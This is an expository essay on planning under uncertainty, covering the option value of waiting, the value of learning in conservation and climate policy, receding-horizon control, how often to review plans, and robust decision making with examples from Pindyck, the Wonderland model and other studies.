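The threshold for investing is lower if the opportunity might disappear. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If a firm in the main example faced a 10% chance each year that a rival would make its project worthless, it should invest once the project was worth about 1.5 times its cost, instead of twice its cost. A firm in a crowded industry may therefore have little reason to wait.

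Pindyck thinks the theory explains what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies spent less on developing oilfields but paid more than ever for the right to drill in new ones. Lower prices alone could explain the fall in development, but not why they paid more for drilling rights. The formula fits this episode better than the usual rule does, but one episode can't establish that firms follow the formula.

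In practice the threshold is likely to be rough, because a firm has to estimate volatility from past records and hope that it stays the same. But the firm can decide now what project value would justify investing and then track that value, without predicting when the project will become worthwhile.

### The same argument for wild land

McDonald and Siegel begin their paper with a canal that the government might dig through Everglades National Park. The government could build the canal later, but it could not restore the park after digging. They conclude that the government should dig only if the canal's benefits exceed its costs, including the loss of the park, by some margin.

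Economists had already made this argument about conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) later clarified what the option value measures.

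Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a version with two periods. A planner decides how much of a piece of wild land to develop now and how much to develop later. Nobody can reverse development, and nobody yet knows the later benefits of developing or preserving the land. If the planner develops everything now, later information is useless because there is nothing left to decide. If the planner leaves the land alone, and learns the benefits before the second decision, the information adds

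E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the later benefits of preservation and development, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The expression compares choosing after learning with choosing the better average now. It can't be negative, since the planner is free to ignore the information.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of maize that researchers found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back each year without replanting, so breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann imagined a planner deciding, before the discovery, whether to preserve or develop the plant's habitat. They gave preservation a 25% chance of bringing any later benefit, up to $6.8 billion. Expected later benefits were $3.1 billion from development and only $0.8 billion from preservation,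 but the option value still came to $328 million. The planner should develop the land at once only if doing so would bring at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

This option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, differs from Pindyck's. In Pindyck's factory example, if the firm waited but learned nothing, it would build next year and gain $273. Learning the price raises this gain to $386. The conservation economists would count the $114 increase as the option value. Pindyck also subtracts the $27 the firm loses through delay, leaving $86.

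Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two ideas were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate disputed this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, distinguishing between the gain from information and the effect of postponement. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that both sides had overlooked what a decision-maker would do if they expected to learn nothing. The two values can coincide if that person would still postpone, but they differ if that person would go ahead, as Pindyck's firm would.

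Confusing the two can lead to a bad decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that the value of waiting includes more than the value of learning. Someone who compared only the $300 value of building the factory now with the $114 value of learning would wrongly build immediately. The value of waiting also includes the $273 that the firm could make by building next year without learning anything, which brings the total to $386.

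There is little evidence on how large these values are for real landscapes. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest. But uncertainty mattered much less than how they valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, or how fast they expected forest to become more valuable. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. This was a small survey about hypothetical payments, so the Costa Rican result is probably a better guide for a government deciding about land, though it would be risky to generalise from one country.

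### Expecting to learn can justify doing less now

In Fisher and Hanemann's all-or-nothing choice, expecting to learn never makes immediate development more attractive. But Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to learn more can justify a more flexible first step under some conditions and a less flexible one under others.

Suppose a country will emit 100 units of greenhouse gas over two decades unless it acts. Cutting x units in a decade costs x². The damage is the square of its remaining emissions, multiplied by either 0 or 2, with equal chances. If the country will never find out which, it should cut 33 units in each decade. If it will find out after the first decade, it should cut only 25 units at first, then another 50 if the damage is severe and none otherwise. Early cuts leave later governments with less pollution to deal with, but the prospect of learning still favors a smaller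 early cut, because the country can cut much more later if the damage turns out to be severe.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his analysis can't be used to tell which way the effect goes. When they added learning to an empirical climate model, they found that under most assumptions the best current cut was smaller if better information was expected. A smaller cut can still be above zero, like the 25 units in the example.

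The result also depends on how fast people can respond. If the country in the example could cut no more than 33 units in a decade, however bad the news, it should cut 33 units in the first decade whether or not it expected to learn more. Long lead times can therefore remove the reason to start slowly.

The case for early prevention also depends on people's attitudes to risk. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause harm later, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, where u is the utility of consumption, measures how much people dislike a small gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save.

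In a utility function that economists often use, absolute risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where γ is a constant, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Economists commonly assume that γ is at least 1, in which case the prospect of better science gives no reason to start prevention earlier. Gollier and Treich concluded in a chapter on precaution that the general advice to stay more flexible when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis.

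These results seriously weaken the idea that uncertainty always calls for a cautious first step, but they weaken the case for revisable plans much less. In the emissions example, the country's expected total cost is a quarter lower if it can learn and adjust, even though it cuts emissions less at first. It can safely cut less only because it hasn't settled the second decade's policy in advance.

### When waiting is irreversible too

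The factory example is hard to apply to climate policy because both acting and waiting have lasting effects. The OECD notes that a government can't recover what it spends on controlling emissions, but postponing control may allow warming that nobody can reverse. The aim of keeping options open is therefore a reason both to wait and to act, and doesn't settle which the government should do.

The government has to compare what each choice would take away from later decision-makers. If it builds a wind farm that turns out to be unnecessary, it loses only the money it spent. If it allows an ice sheet to pass the point at which melting becomes unstoppable, coastal cities will face the consequences for centuries. But a vast programme of early spending could also crowd out projects that later people would have valued more. The comparison depends on the size, duration and likelihood of each loss,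 which the government has to estimate even if it chooses to postpone.

### Information that comes only from acting

Waiting is also less valuable if people can learn only by acting. In 1984, Miller and Lad, and separately Freeman, considered cases where people could discover the effects of developing land only by developing some of it. According to Attanasi and Montesano's *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (2010), both papers found that it is then best to develop at least a small part of the land immediately.

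Freeman assumed that even a small amount of development would reveal everything. Attanasi and Montesano assume, more realistically, that the chance of learning rises with the amount of development. An oil company that drills deeper, for example, is more likely to find out whether there is oil. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and felling more to learn more may cause the extinction.

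Attanasi and Montesano call the additional gain from this kind of learning the testing value. It can lead people to preserve more, because someone who would otherwise have developed the whole area may try developing only part of it first. Similarly, if Pindyck's firm could discover next year's price only by running a small pilot plant now, it should be willing to pay up to $86 for the plant, even if the plant earned nothing.

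In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014), Sweder van Wijnbergen and Tim Willems argue that people who doubt that emissions cause warming should still want to reduce them, because the effect would help to show who is right. Raising emissions would also provide evidence, but nobody could reverse the result. The argument is clever but probably of limited practical use. Temperatures vary naturally and respond slowly, so a clear answer could take decades. The argument still undermines the claim that doubters should do nothing until the evidence improves.

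### Checking whether to postpone

Keeping options open is good advice if acting would be harder to undo than waiting, and if information that could change the decision will arrive in time without anyone having to act first. The expected gain from that information must also exceed the loss from delay. When people can choose how much to do, as with cutting emissions, these conditions support leaving later steps open but don't determine how large the first step should be.

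Boston's harbour barrier seems to meet the conditions for postponing a decision. The city could not recover the billions it would spend on a barrier it turned out not to need. Measurements of the sea will improve whether or not Boston builds anything, and could plausibly change the decision. The case for waiting also depends on shore defences to prevent floods in the meantime, and would be far weaker without them.

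Boston can't calculate the option value of waiting as precisely as Pindyck did, but waiting may still help if it narrows the range of reasonable estimates of sea-level rise. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if people can't learn more in the meantime, so a government that wants to postpone a decision should be able to say what it expects to learn and roughly when.

The value of waiting also depends on who will decide later. Pindyck gets $386 by assuming that the firm will build next year if the price rises. If there were more than a 22% chance that its managers would then hesitate and miss the opportunity, waiting would be worth less than the $300 from building now, so the firm should not wait.

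## Planning far ahead and committing only to the next step

People who leave later decisions open still have to choose a first step. Whether that step is good depends on what could follow it, so they may have to plan far ahead even if they intend to carry out only that step before planning again.

The essay *Against long term thinking* gives an example from kalah, a board game in which two players move stones around a small board to score points and capture each other's stones. A typical game lasts 20 to 30 moves and ends when one player's side is empty. That player wins all the stones left on the other side. In high school, the author wrote a kalah program that searched through moves by brute force. When it searched only four or five moves ahead, people beat it easily by planning for the stones won at the end. After the author made the search fast enough to reach seven or eight moves ahead,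 the program won every game.

For most of each game, the search still could not reach the end. The program counted only the points scored within its eight moves. But a player with plenty of safe moves tends to score more towards the end of such a window, so the points were a reasonable stand-in for control of the board. The program played only the first of its eight moves, then searched eight moves ahead again from the new position once both players had moved. By the time the search could reach the end of the game, the program already had the control it needed to take the windfall.

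This method is receding-horizon planning, and it works as a loop:

1. Observe the present situation.
2. Find the best sequence of actions over the next several steps, with some way of scoring the position at the end.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Observe the result and plan again from there.

Engineers have long known this idea. Rawlings and McAllister recount in *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control* that a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus describes it almost in passing, as though most specialists already knew it. But engineers did not yet have computers fast enough to replan while a machine was running. Chemical plants and refineries adopted the method in the 1970s under the name model predictive control, and it later spread to flight control, robotics and power systems.

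The kalah story is a weak test of replanning because both versions of the program replanned at every turn and differed only in how far they looked ahead. It does suggest that a player can do very well without looking ahead to the end of the game, if it looks far enough for the score to reflect who is in control.

### When the score at the end misleads

The first version of the program lost because points scored within four or five moves poorly predicted who would get the windfall. Chess programs have long used richer scores. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) lists the balance of pieces, their mobility and their safety as typical ingredients, which programmers mostly weighted by trial and error. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) point out that a score can be wrong by the same amount for every position without doing harm,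 because the planner uses only the differences between scores.

A more serious problem arises when a cost falls just after the period a plan covers. Suppose a town can sign a contract that costs $1 million now, brings in $10 million in the third year and leaves a $20 million clean-up bill in the fourth. A council that looks two years ahead refuses, because it sees only the initial cost. One that looks three years ahead signs, and one that looks four years ahead refuses. The three-year council would also have refused if it had counted the coming bill as a debt in its accounts.

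Looking further ahead can lead to a worse decision. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found cases of this in two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They concluded that the problem is more common than researchers had thought. One likely reason is that a deeper search compares a larger number of distant positions and may choose one that was mistakenly scored too high.

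The kalah essay uses the game to argue that civilisation should look 10 to 100 years ahead, instead of the 10,000 years favoured by the Long Now Foundation, because events in the next century, above all the arrival of strong AI, will largely decide who controls what comes later. The author says that anyone who wants to justify a longer horizon must name a consideration that matters only in the very long term, or matters differently then. Nuclear waste is a fairly good candidate, since a store could be harmless for centuries and then leak. The comparison with kalah also makes planning look easier than it is. The programmer could play many games to see whether points went with winning, whereas nobody can rerun a century to check which present advantages lead to control of the next one.

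### Fixed sequences, recomputed sequences and rules

Control theorists distinguish between ways of using a plan that people often group together as "being flexible". A school district's building decisions show the difference. This year the district must put up either a plain building for $40 million or one designed to be extended, which costs $41 million. There is a 50% chance that enrolment will grow, and the district will find out next year. If enrolment has grown, the district must either extend the building or spend $20 million on taking the extra pupils elsewhere. An extension costs $16 million on the plain building and $10 million on the other.

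If the district has to make both decisions now, the cheapest plan is to build the plain school and never extend it. That costs $40 million plus an even chance of another $20 million, or $50 million on average. The extendable building would average $51 million, whether the district committed to extending it or to leaving it alone.

Control theorists call this fixed sequence open-loop control. In open-loop feedback control, the district plans the best fixed sequence, carries out the first step, and then makes a new plan using what it has learned. It still builds the plain school, but if enrolment grows, it sees when it replans that an extension is cheaper than moving the pupils.

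A closed-loop policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Someone choosing such a policy knows from the start that the district will extend the building only if it needs to, and so can see that the extendable building is worth the extra $1 million.

| Method | First year | If enrolment grows | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Plain building, $40m | Move pupils, $20m | $50m |
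| Sequence recomputed after a year | Plain building, $40m | Extend, $16m | $48m |
| Full rule | Extendable building, $41m | Extend, $10m | $46m |

On average, the best rule does at least as well as the recomputed sequence, which does at least as well as the fixed one. This is because the possible rules include doing whatever the replanner would do, and the replanner can always keep the old sequence. The ordering assumes that planners have the right probabilities, weigh every outcome, plan to the same end date and can revise for free. It is no longer guaranteed if they plan only part of the way to the end date, as the town's contract shows. The 2009 lecture notes state the result for recomputed sequences but present it as a weak one, because fixed sequences are often so bad that doing at least as well is no great achievement.

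The second $2 million saving matters more for long-term planning. If a district reconsiders its plan every year but ignores those future revisions when choosing its next step, it will keep choosing steps that make sense only if the plan never changes. To get the full benefit, it has to expect to revise the plan and pay for whatever makes those revisions cheaper.

Engineers at Shell met this difficulty in 1988, according to Rawlings and McAllister. They tried to make a controller more robust by having it choose the sequence of actions with the best worst-case result. They reported at a workshop in Houston that it was no more robust than an ordinary controller. A few years later, the control theorist David Mayne explained that the engineers had optimised over sequences of actions, but robustness requires optimising over rules for choosing actions.

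Full rules are hard to work out in practice because the number of situations they must cover grows very fast. If each year can turn out in three ways, ten years can unfold in 59,049 ways. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* gives the example of a small network of ten queues, each holding up to 20 jobs, which has about 10 trillion possible states. People replan partly because they cannot work out all their responses in advance.

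A rule also depends on the model behind it. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a rule under conditions different from those it was optimal for. Keeping the old rule performed much worse than the best possible response, while replanning with the new values performed almost as well as that response. The replanner had the considerable advantage of knowing the new values. Under deep uncertainty, people may not even be able to list what they might observe, so a rule meant to cover everything is in effect another fixed plan.

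### When planning on averages loses nothing

Replanning is much easier if the planner can replace each uncertain quantity with its average, solve the problem as if nothing were uncertain, and correct for surprises at the next review. In the 1950s, the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed that for one class of problems this shortcut, known as certainty equivalence, leads to decisions as good as those made by taking the uncertainty fully into account.

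Its simplest case needs only one decision. Someone chooses a level u to match an unknown quantity w, and pays the square of the gap between them. The expected cost is

E[(w − u)²] = (E[w] − u)² + Var(w)

The variance makes the outcome worse on average, but the planner can't change it. The first term is smallest when u equals the average of w, so two people who agree on that average will make the same choice, even if one is far less certain about w. The result extends to many steps if the system is linear (effects are proportional to their causes and add up) and costs are quadratic (they rise with the square of the error). In the standard version, the disturbances are also normally distributed, and the planner acts on the best current estimate of anything they can't observe directly.

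"Planning on averages" is harder to define than it sounds, as van de Water and Willems (1981) point out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. Suppose the sides of a square field are equally likely to be 1 or 3 metres long. The field's average area is 5 square metres, but a field with sides of the average length, 2 metres, has an area of 4. A planner who replaces uncertain quantities with averages will get different answers depending on how they write the problem down. Van de Water and Willems avoid this by having the planner work out the best action in each possible case, then average those actions, given what they have observed.

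Outside these conditions, planning on averages can be costly. If each centimetre a sea wall is too low costs nine times as much as each centimetre it is too high, the best height is one that the water has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Planning on averages also ignores the value of waiting before an irreversible decision. Pindyck's factory owner, planning on an average price of $100, would build at once and lose the $86 that the option to wait is worth.

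Replanning may not make up for ignoring uncertainty. Suppose a reservoir manager replans each month for average rainfall and leaves room for no more than that. If each month brings a 10% chance of a storm that causes $50 million of flooding unless the reservoir has spare room, the expected loss is $5 million a month. A fixed schedule that always leaves enough room would lose only $1 million worth of water a month. This is consistent with the earlier ordering, which applies only to replanners who weigh all the outcomes. *A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) found that recomputing sequences with the uncertainty taken into account came about ten times closer to the best possible profit than replanning on averages, but took much more computing.

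When disturbances are small, a plan that ignores them may be good enough. Rawlings and McAllister show that a controller using such plans can keep a system near its target, as long as it replans after each disturbance and none is too large.

Certainty equivalence also requires that actions do not affect what the planner will learn. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard problem with one in which larger actions produce clearer observations. In the standard problem, planning on estimates is optimal, and a fixed sequence of actions falls further behind with every step. In the other problem, a planner who thinks the system is near its target takes only small actions, and so learns little about whether it is. If actions reveal very little, no method does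 much better than a fixed sequence, however long the task lasts. If they reveal a lot, planning on estimates has a steadily growing advantage over a fixed sequence. In a range between these extremes, planning on estimates gains almost nothing, but the advantage keeps growing for a planner who occasionally takes a larger action just to get a better reading. A government that regularly reviews its policies could fail in the same way if it never tries anything on a large enough scale to show whether it works.

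### How often to review

If reviews were free, people would have little reason to limit them. According to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, it is always rational to gather free, reliable information before deciding. Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue in *Don't look now* that this may be false, and that the right advice is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question. A review follows this advice only if its findings could change the plan.

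Real reviews cost money and attention, so the review interval, the time between one reconsideration of a plan and the next, involves a trade-off. Suppose each review costs κ and brings the plan fully up to date. Afterwards the plan drifts away from what would now be best, and the variance of the error grows by σ² a year, as in the random walk behind the technology forecasts. Each unit of squared error costs b a year. If t years have passed since the last review, the plan is losing bσ²t a year, which adds up to bσ²T²/2 over an interval of T years. Adding the cost of the review and dividing by T gives the average yearly cost:

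κ/T + bσ²T/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −κ/T² + bσ²/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2κ/(bσ²))

With κ = 2, b = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best interval is four years and the yearly cost is 1, half for reviews and half for errors. Reviewing every year or every 16 years raises the cost to 2.125, nearly all of it for reviews in the first case and for errors in the second. Smaller mistakes in choosing the interval matter much less, since an interval of two or eight years costs 1.25.

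When errors grow faster, reviews should come sooner, but the interval shrinks only with the square root:

| Yearly growth in error variance, σ² | Best interval | Yearly cost at best interval | Yearly cost if reviewed every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 8 years | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 year | 4 | 8.5 |

Error in the estimated trend shortens the best interval further, because its contribution to the variance grows with the square of time. If the planner in the main example had estimated the trend from only five years of data, the best interval would fall from four years to about three.

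If a decision has a lead time of L years, the plan is already L years out of date when it takes effect. This adds bσ²L to the yearly cost but doesn't change the best interval between reviews. With a 30-year lead time, the extra cost in the main example is 7.5 a year, and reviews cannot reduce it. A measure with a 20-year lead time would save 2.5 a year, which is more than the total yearly cost of reviews and drift at the best interval.

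The economist Ricardo Reis uses a similar trade-off to explain how households behave. In *Inattentive Consumers*, acquiring, absorbing and processing information takes effort, so people update their spending plans only occasionally and pay no attention in between. Their spending therefore reacts late to ordinary surprises. It doesn't react late to predictable or extraordinary events, presumably because people have already planned for the first and notice the second at once. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2014), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers*, apply the idea to firms that must pay to find out what price they should charge. In their model, changes in monetary policy have large effects on the real economy only if the time between firms' checks is long or varies a great deal. These models show that infrequent review can be rational. They are weaker evidence that people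 choose the right interval, because economists build them to explain slow movements in spending and prices, which laziness could also produce.

### Schedules that change too often

Factories have much more experience of frequent replanning than governments do. Many use a master production schedule, which sets how much of each finished product to make and when. A computer works out the orders for parts from this. A small change to the schedule can alter orders all the way down the supply chain. Production researchers call this instability "schedule nervousness".

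A plan can change even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a factory needs 40 units a week, pays $100 to set up each batch, and pays $1 to store a unit for a week. If the planner can see three weeks of demand, the cheapest plan is a single batch of 120, which costs $220. When a fourth week comes into view, also with demand of 40, the cheapest plan becomes two batches of 80, which cost $280. The planner therefore cuts the first batch by a third and adds a second in week three. Suppliers that had already begun making parts for 120 units would bear some of the cost of this change. Lee and Markus wrote that if there are no surprises, a recomputed plan should match the rest of the old one, but this holds only if both plans run to the same end date.

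*A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* used simulations to compare five remedies for this kind of instability. Holding extra stock was not worth its cost. A better remedy was to include a cost for each schedule change in the calculation, so that the planner alters the schedule only when the gain is large enough. Another is to freeze the near part of the schedule and leave the rest open. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) found in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* that freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs.

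The results are less consistent when demand is uncertain. *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems* (1993) simulated a company that made two products for stock and lost any sale it couldn't fill at once. Replanning less often lowered costs, made the schedule more stable and reduced shortages, whether or not the company knew future demand. Freezing more of the schedule lowered costs when demand was known but often raised them when it was uncertain. Planning further ahead helped only when demand was known. When it was uncertain, planning four ordering cycles ahead worked better than planning eight.

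Two years later, *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* (1995) reported that freezing the schedule was the most effective way to reduce both instability and cost, even with uncertain demand. The difference from the 1993 study may lie in how much of the schedule the researchers froze. The 1995 result is for a freeze covering the cumulative lead time, the total time needed to obtain parts and make the product. Within that period, the factory has already ordered many of the parts, so a change is expensive and may come too late to help. The 1993 study also tested freezing the entire planning horizon, including weeks for which the factory could still have used better forecasts. Both studies simulated imaginary companies, so neither shows how much real factories would save.

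Managers already seem inclined to leave schedules alone. Rawlings and McAllister describe a 2017 conference at which Rawlings asked a scheduling expert why a plant would not reschedule whenever new information arrived. The expert was appalled and replied that practitioners dislike changes to the schedule. Their dislike is reasonable if changes disrupt other people's work, and the review formula can include that disruption in κ. Suppose that in the main example the planner bears only 0.02 of the cost of 2, and suppliers and staff bear the rest. A planner who counted only the 0.02 would revise the plan about every five months, at a total cost of roughly 5 a year, five times the minimum.

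## Choosing first steps that hold up in many futures

The school district could compare its two buildings because it knew that enrolment had a 50% chance of growing. Under deep uncertainty, planners have no agreed probability like this, but they still have to take a first step. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for ways to choose that step without first agreeing on the odds.

### Counting the good outcomes still within reach

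One early method came from operational research, which applies mathematics to the decisions of organisations. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered firms that expand through a series of investments over many years. A scheme that looks best at the start may turn out to be a poor one before the firm has finished it. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed judging the first investment by how many good outcomes it leaves within reach. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the score for a first decision dᵢ as

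n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

where n(S) is the number of acceptable options at the end of the planning period and n(Sᵢ) is the number of those that the first decision leaves open.

Suppose a health authority has to buy a site for a hospital now, and can list eight arrangements of services that would be acceptable in 20 years. A large site on the edge of town allows six of the eight, for a score of 0.75. A small central site allows three, for a score of 0.375. The authority doesn't have to say how likely it is to want each arrangement. It commits only to the site and can change the rest of the plan later.

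The score ignores how good the options are. One of the three arrangements that the central site allows might be far better than all the others. Option value accounts for this by weighting each later option by its worth, but calculating it requires probabilities that the authority doesn't have. The score also depends on how people draw up the list. If someone splits one arrangement that only the central site allows into six slightly different versions, there are 13 acceptable options. The central site now allows eight of them and the large site still allows six, so the ranking reverses although the sites haven't changed. Planners can reduce these problems by setting a high standard for "acceptable" and grouping similar options, but the score is too crude to settle a decision alone.

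The robustness score also doesn't measure bad outcomes. Rizakou (1995), in *Scenario-Robustness Methodology*, added a second measure, debility, for the undesirable options that a first decision leaves open, and let planners choose how much weight to give each measure. If the large site left four of five bad arrangements possible and the central site left only one, their debilities would be 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting debility from robustness would then favour the central site, which would score 0.175 against −0.05 for the large site. Rizakou applied the method to planning British health services for people with HIV and AIDS, when nobody knew how many patients there would be or when better drugs would arrive.

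Planners can calculate the scores separately for several futures, as Rizakou did with three possibilities for drug treatment. The large site might score 0.75 if the population grows and 0.25 if it shrinks, with the scores reversed for the central site. The authority then has to decide which future matters more, a question close to the one it was trying to avoid.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

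In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used computers to put off for as long as possible the question of what the long-term future will bring. With their method, robust decision making, planners instead ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. A robust decision gives acceptable results across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best choice in any of them.

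Analysts first list candidate strategies, the uncertainties that nobody can control, competing ideas of how the system works, and the standards by which different people would judge the result. They put these into a simulation and run it hundreds or even millions of times with different assumptions. When a strategy does reasonably well in most runs, they use the computer to search for futures in which it does badly. They then redesign the strategy to cope with those futures and search again. They stop when the remaining failures seem tolerable or when they run out of time or ideas.

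The simulation has to produce a wide variety of futures, but it does not have to predict anything. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because people can later examine futures that look suspicious and discard them.

To compare strategies, the analysts calculate regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best available one in the same future. Suppose a town can draw its water from a river or build a reservoir, with these benefits after costs:

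| | River keeps flowing | River dries up |
|---|---|---|
| Use the river | $100m | $0 |
| Build a reservoir | $80m | $80m |

The town's regret is $80 million if it uses the river and the river dries up, and $20 million if it builds the reservoir and the river keeps flowing. A rule associated with the statistician L. J. Savage is to choose the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the reservoir. But if the river has only a 10% chance of drying up, using it is worth $90 million on average, or $10 million more than the reservoir. A town that always follows this rule can therefore expect to end up poorer.

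Lempert and colleagues look for strategies with small regret in most futures, rather than applying Savage's rule mechanically. At the end, they ask how likely a strategy's failures would have to be to justify a different choice. In this example, the reservoir is better on average only if the chance of the river drying up is above 20%. Officials who put it at 5% and 15% could agree to use the river without settling their disagreement, much like the optimist and the pessimist in Pindyck's factory example.

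### A simulated century of growth and pollution

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a decades-old debate about how to keep economies growing through the 21st century without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple existing model called Wonderland, which tracks income, population and the environment in a rich North and a poorer South. Pollution in the model does lasting harm once it passes a threshold that nobody can identify beforehand. The 43 inputs include growth rates, the cost of reducing pollution, the fragility of the environment, and the values and abilities of later governments.

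In this model, today's governments can act only by taxing pollution. The tax speeds up decoupling, the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output. The policy stays in place until people notice the environment deteriorating, after which later governments choose their own.

The researchers scored each run by the average yearly improvement in income and life expectancy, giving less weight to later years. They used four versions of the score, which covered either the North or the whole world and either included or left out the state of the environment. On the worldwide version without the environment, the 20th century scores 2.1%, while the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore very large, roughly the difference between the 20th century and a hundred years of depression and war.

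They first tested 16 fixed policies, which sped up decoupling by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. One of these, Slight Speed-Up, added one point in both. It had little or no regret in almost all of the 121 combinations of economic growth and decoupling when judged by income and life expectancy in the North. On the worldwide score that included the environment, it failed badly wherever growth outpaced decoupling. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, worked in many of those futures but spent too much in futures where the problem would largely have solved itself. A wider search found that each of the 16 policies failed badly in many futures on at least one score.

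Planners who considered only a handful of scenarios could easily have missed this. The Global Scenario Group, which studied paths to sustainability, had described futures in which present trends continued, society broke down, or people adopted less materialistic values. Slight Speed-Up did well in simulated versions of all three, on all four scores. But it could fail catastrophically if the assumptions behind the breakdown scenario changed slightly.

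The researchers then tried policies that set a target and adjust the tax each year to reach it. The strictest, No Increase, required decoupling to catch up with economic growth by 2010, whatever the cost. It seemed robust until a computer search found a future in which reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as experience suggested. In that future, the target severely damaged the Southern economy, and the worldwide score including the environment was −7%. A policy that set a strict target only for the North would have scored 6%, so No Increase had a regret of 13 points.

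This failure led to Safety Valve, which has the same target but relaxes it if the yearly cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. In a sample of 2,278 futures, Safety Valve's regret exceeded two points in only 51. In the worst of these, people were extremely vulnerable to pollution, and the relaxed target allowed waves of epidemics. Safety Valve scored −10% in that future, compared with −2% for the best alternative.

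Over those 51 futures taken together, the policy with the lowest average regret enforced looser targets regardless of cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that governments should prefer it to Safety Valve only if they thought each of the 51 failures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227 futures. The chance that Safety Valve would fail would then be about

(10 × 51) / (2,227 + 10 × 51) = 19%

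instead of the 2% implied by treating all the futures as equally likely. This is a much easier question to put to a minister than 43 separate questions about the next century.

The researchers also asked a panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel proposed a technological leap, a global epidemic and a generation that did not care about the natural world. None changed the results much, although allowing for a technological leap at some point in the century cut the required odds from nearly ten times to about five. This lowers the 19% to about 12%. Lempert and colleagues thought the panel would undoubtedly have found more damaging surprises with more time or a more flexible model.

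The results support adjustable policies, but less firmly than they seem to. The researchers compared fixed policies with other fixed policies when measuring regret, and target-based policies mainly with other target-based ones, so the two sets of regrets aren't directly comparable. The simulated governments also made every adjustment on time, which real governments may not do. A plan that leaves more to later governments is also more exposed to their failings. Safety Valve's success depended heavily on the values and abilities of later decision-makers, whereas No Increase's depended more on economic conditions.

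Safety Valve also differs from a promise to think again, because its designers decided at the start what would relax the target and by how much. It is closer to the control theorists' full rule than to a sequence that someone recomputes every year. Lempert and colleagues did not offer it as advice to real governments, since their model left out education, research and most other things a government might try.

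### How much still rests on judgement

Robust decision making still requires people to judge which futures are plausible. The researchers drew 5,000 futures and kept 2,278, discarding the rest because the population in 2050 fell outside the range they considered believable. They also chose the range of every other input. If they had allowed for higher costs or a more fragile environment, the share of futures in which Safety Valve failed could have been quite different. The odds calculation also treats all the futures within each group as equally likely, which is an assumption about probability, even though nobody had to state it at the start.

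A model can also rule out a future without anyone intending it to. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a much more detailed model of the world, but its equations assumed that markets would keep working throughout the century. It could not produce a breakdown of society, so nobody could have used it to find out which policies might prevent one.

Lempert and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks an important future is missing can add it and rerun the analysis. This is a good answer if the aim is to discover how a strategy could fail, because one believable example is enough to justify a redesign. It is less convincing as a defence of figures such as 2%, because adding futures changes the percentage without making it a better estimate of the real chance of failure.

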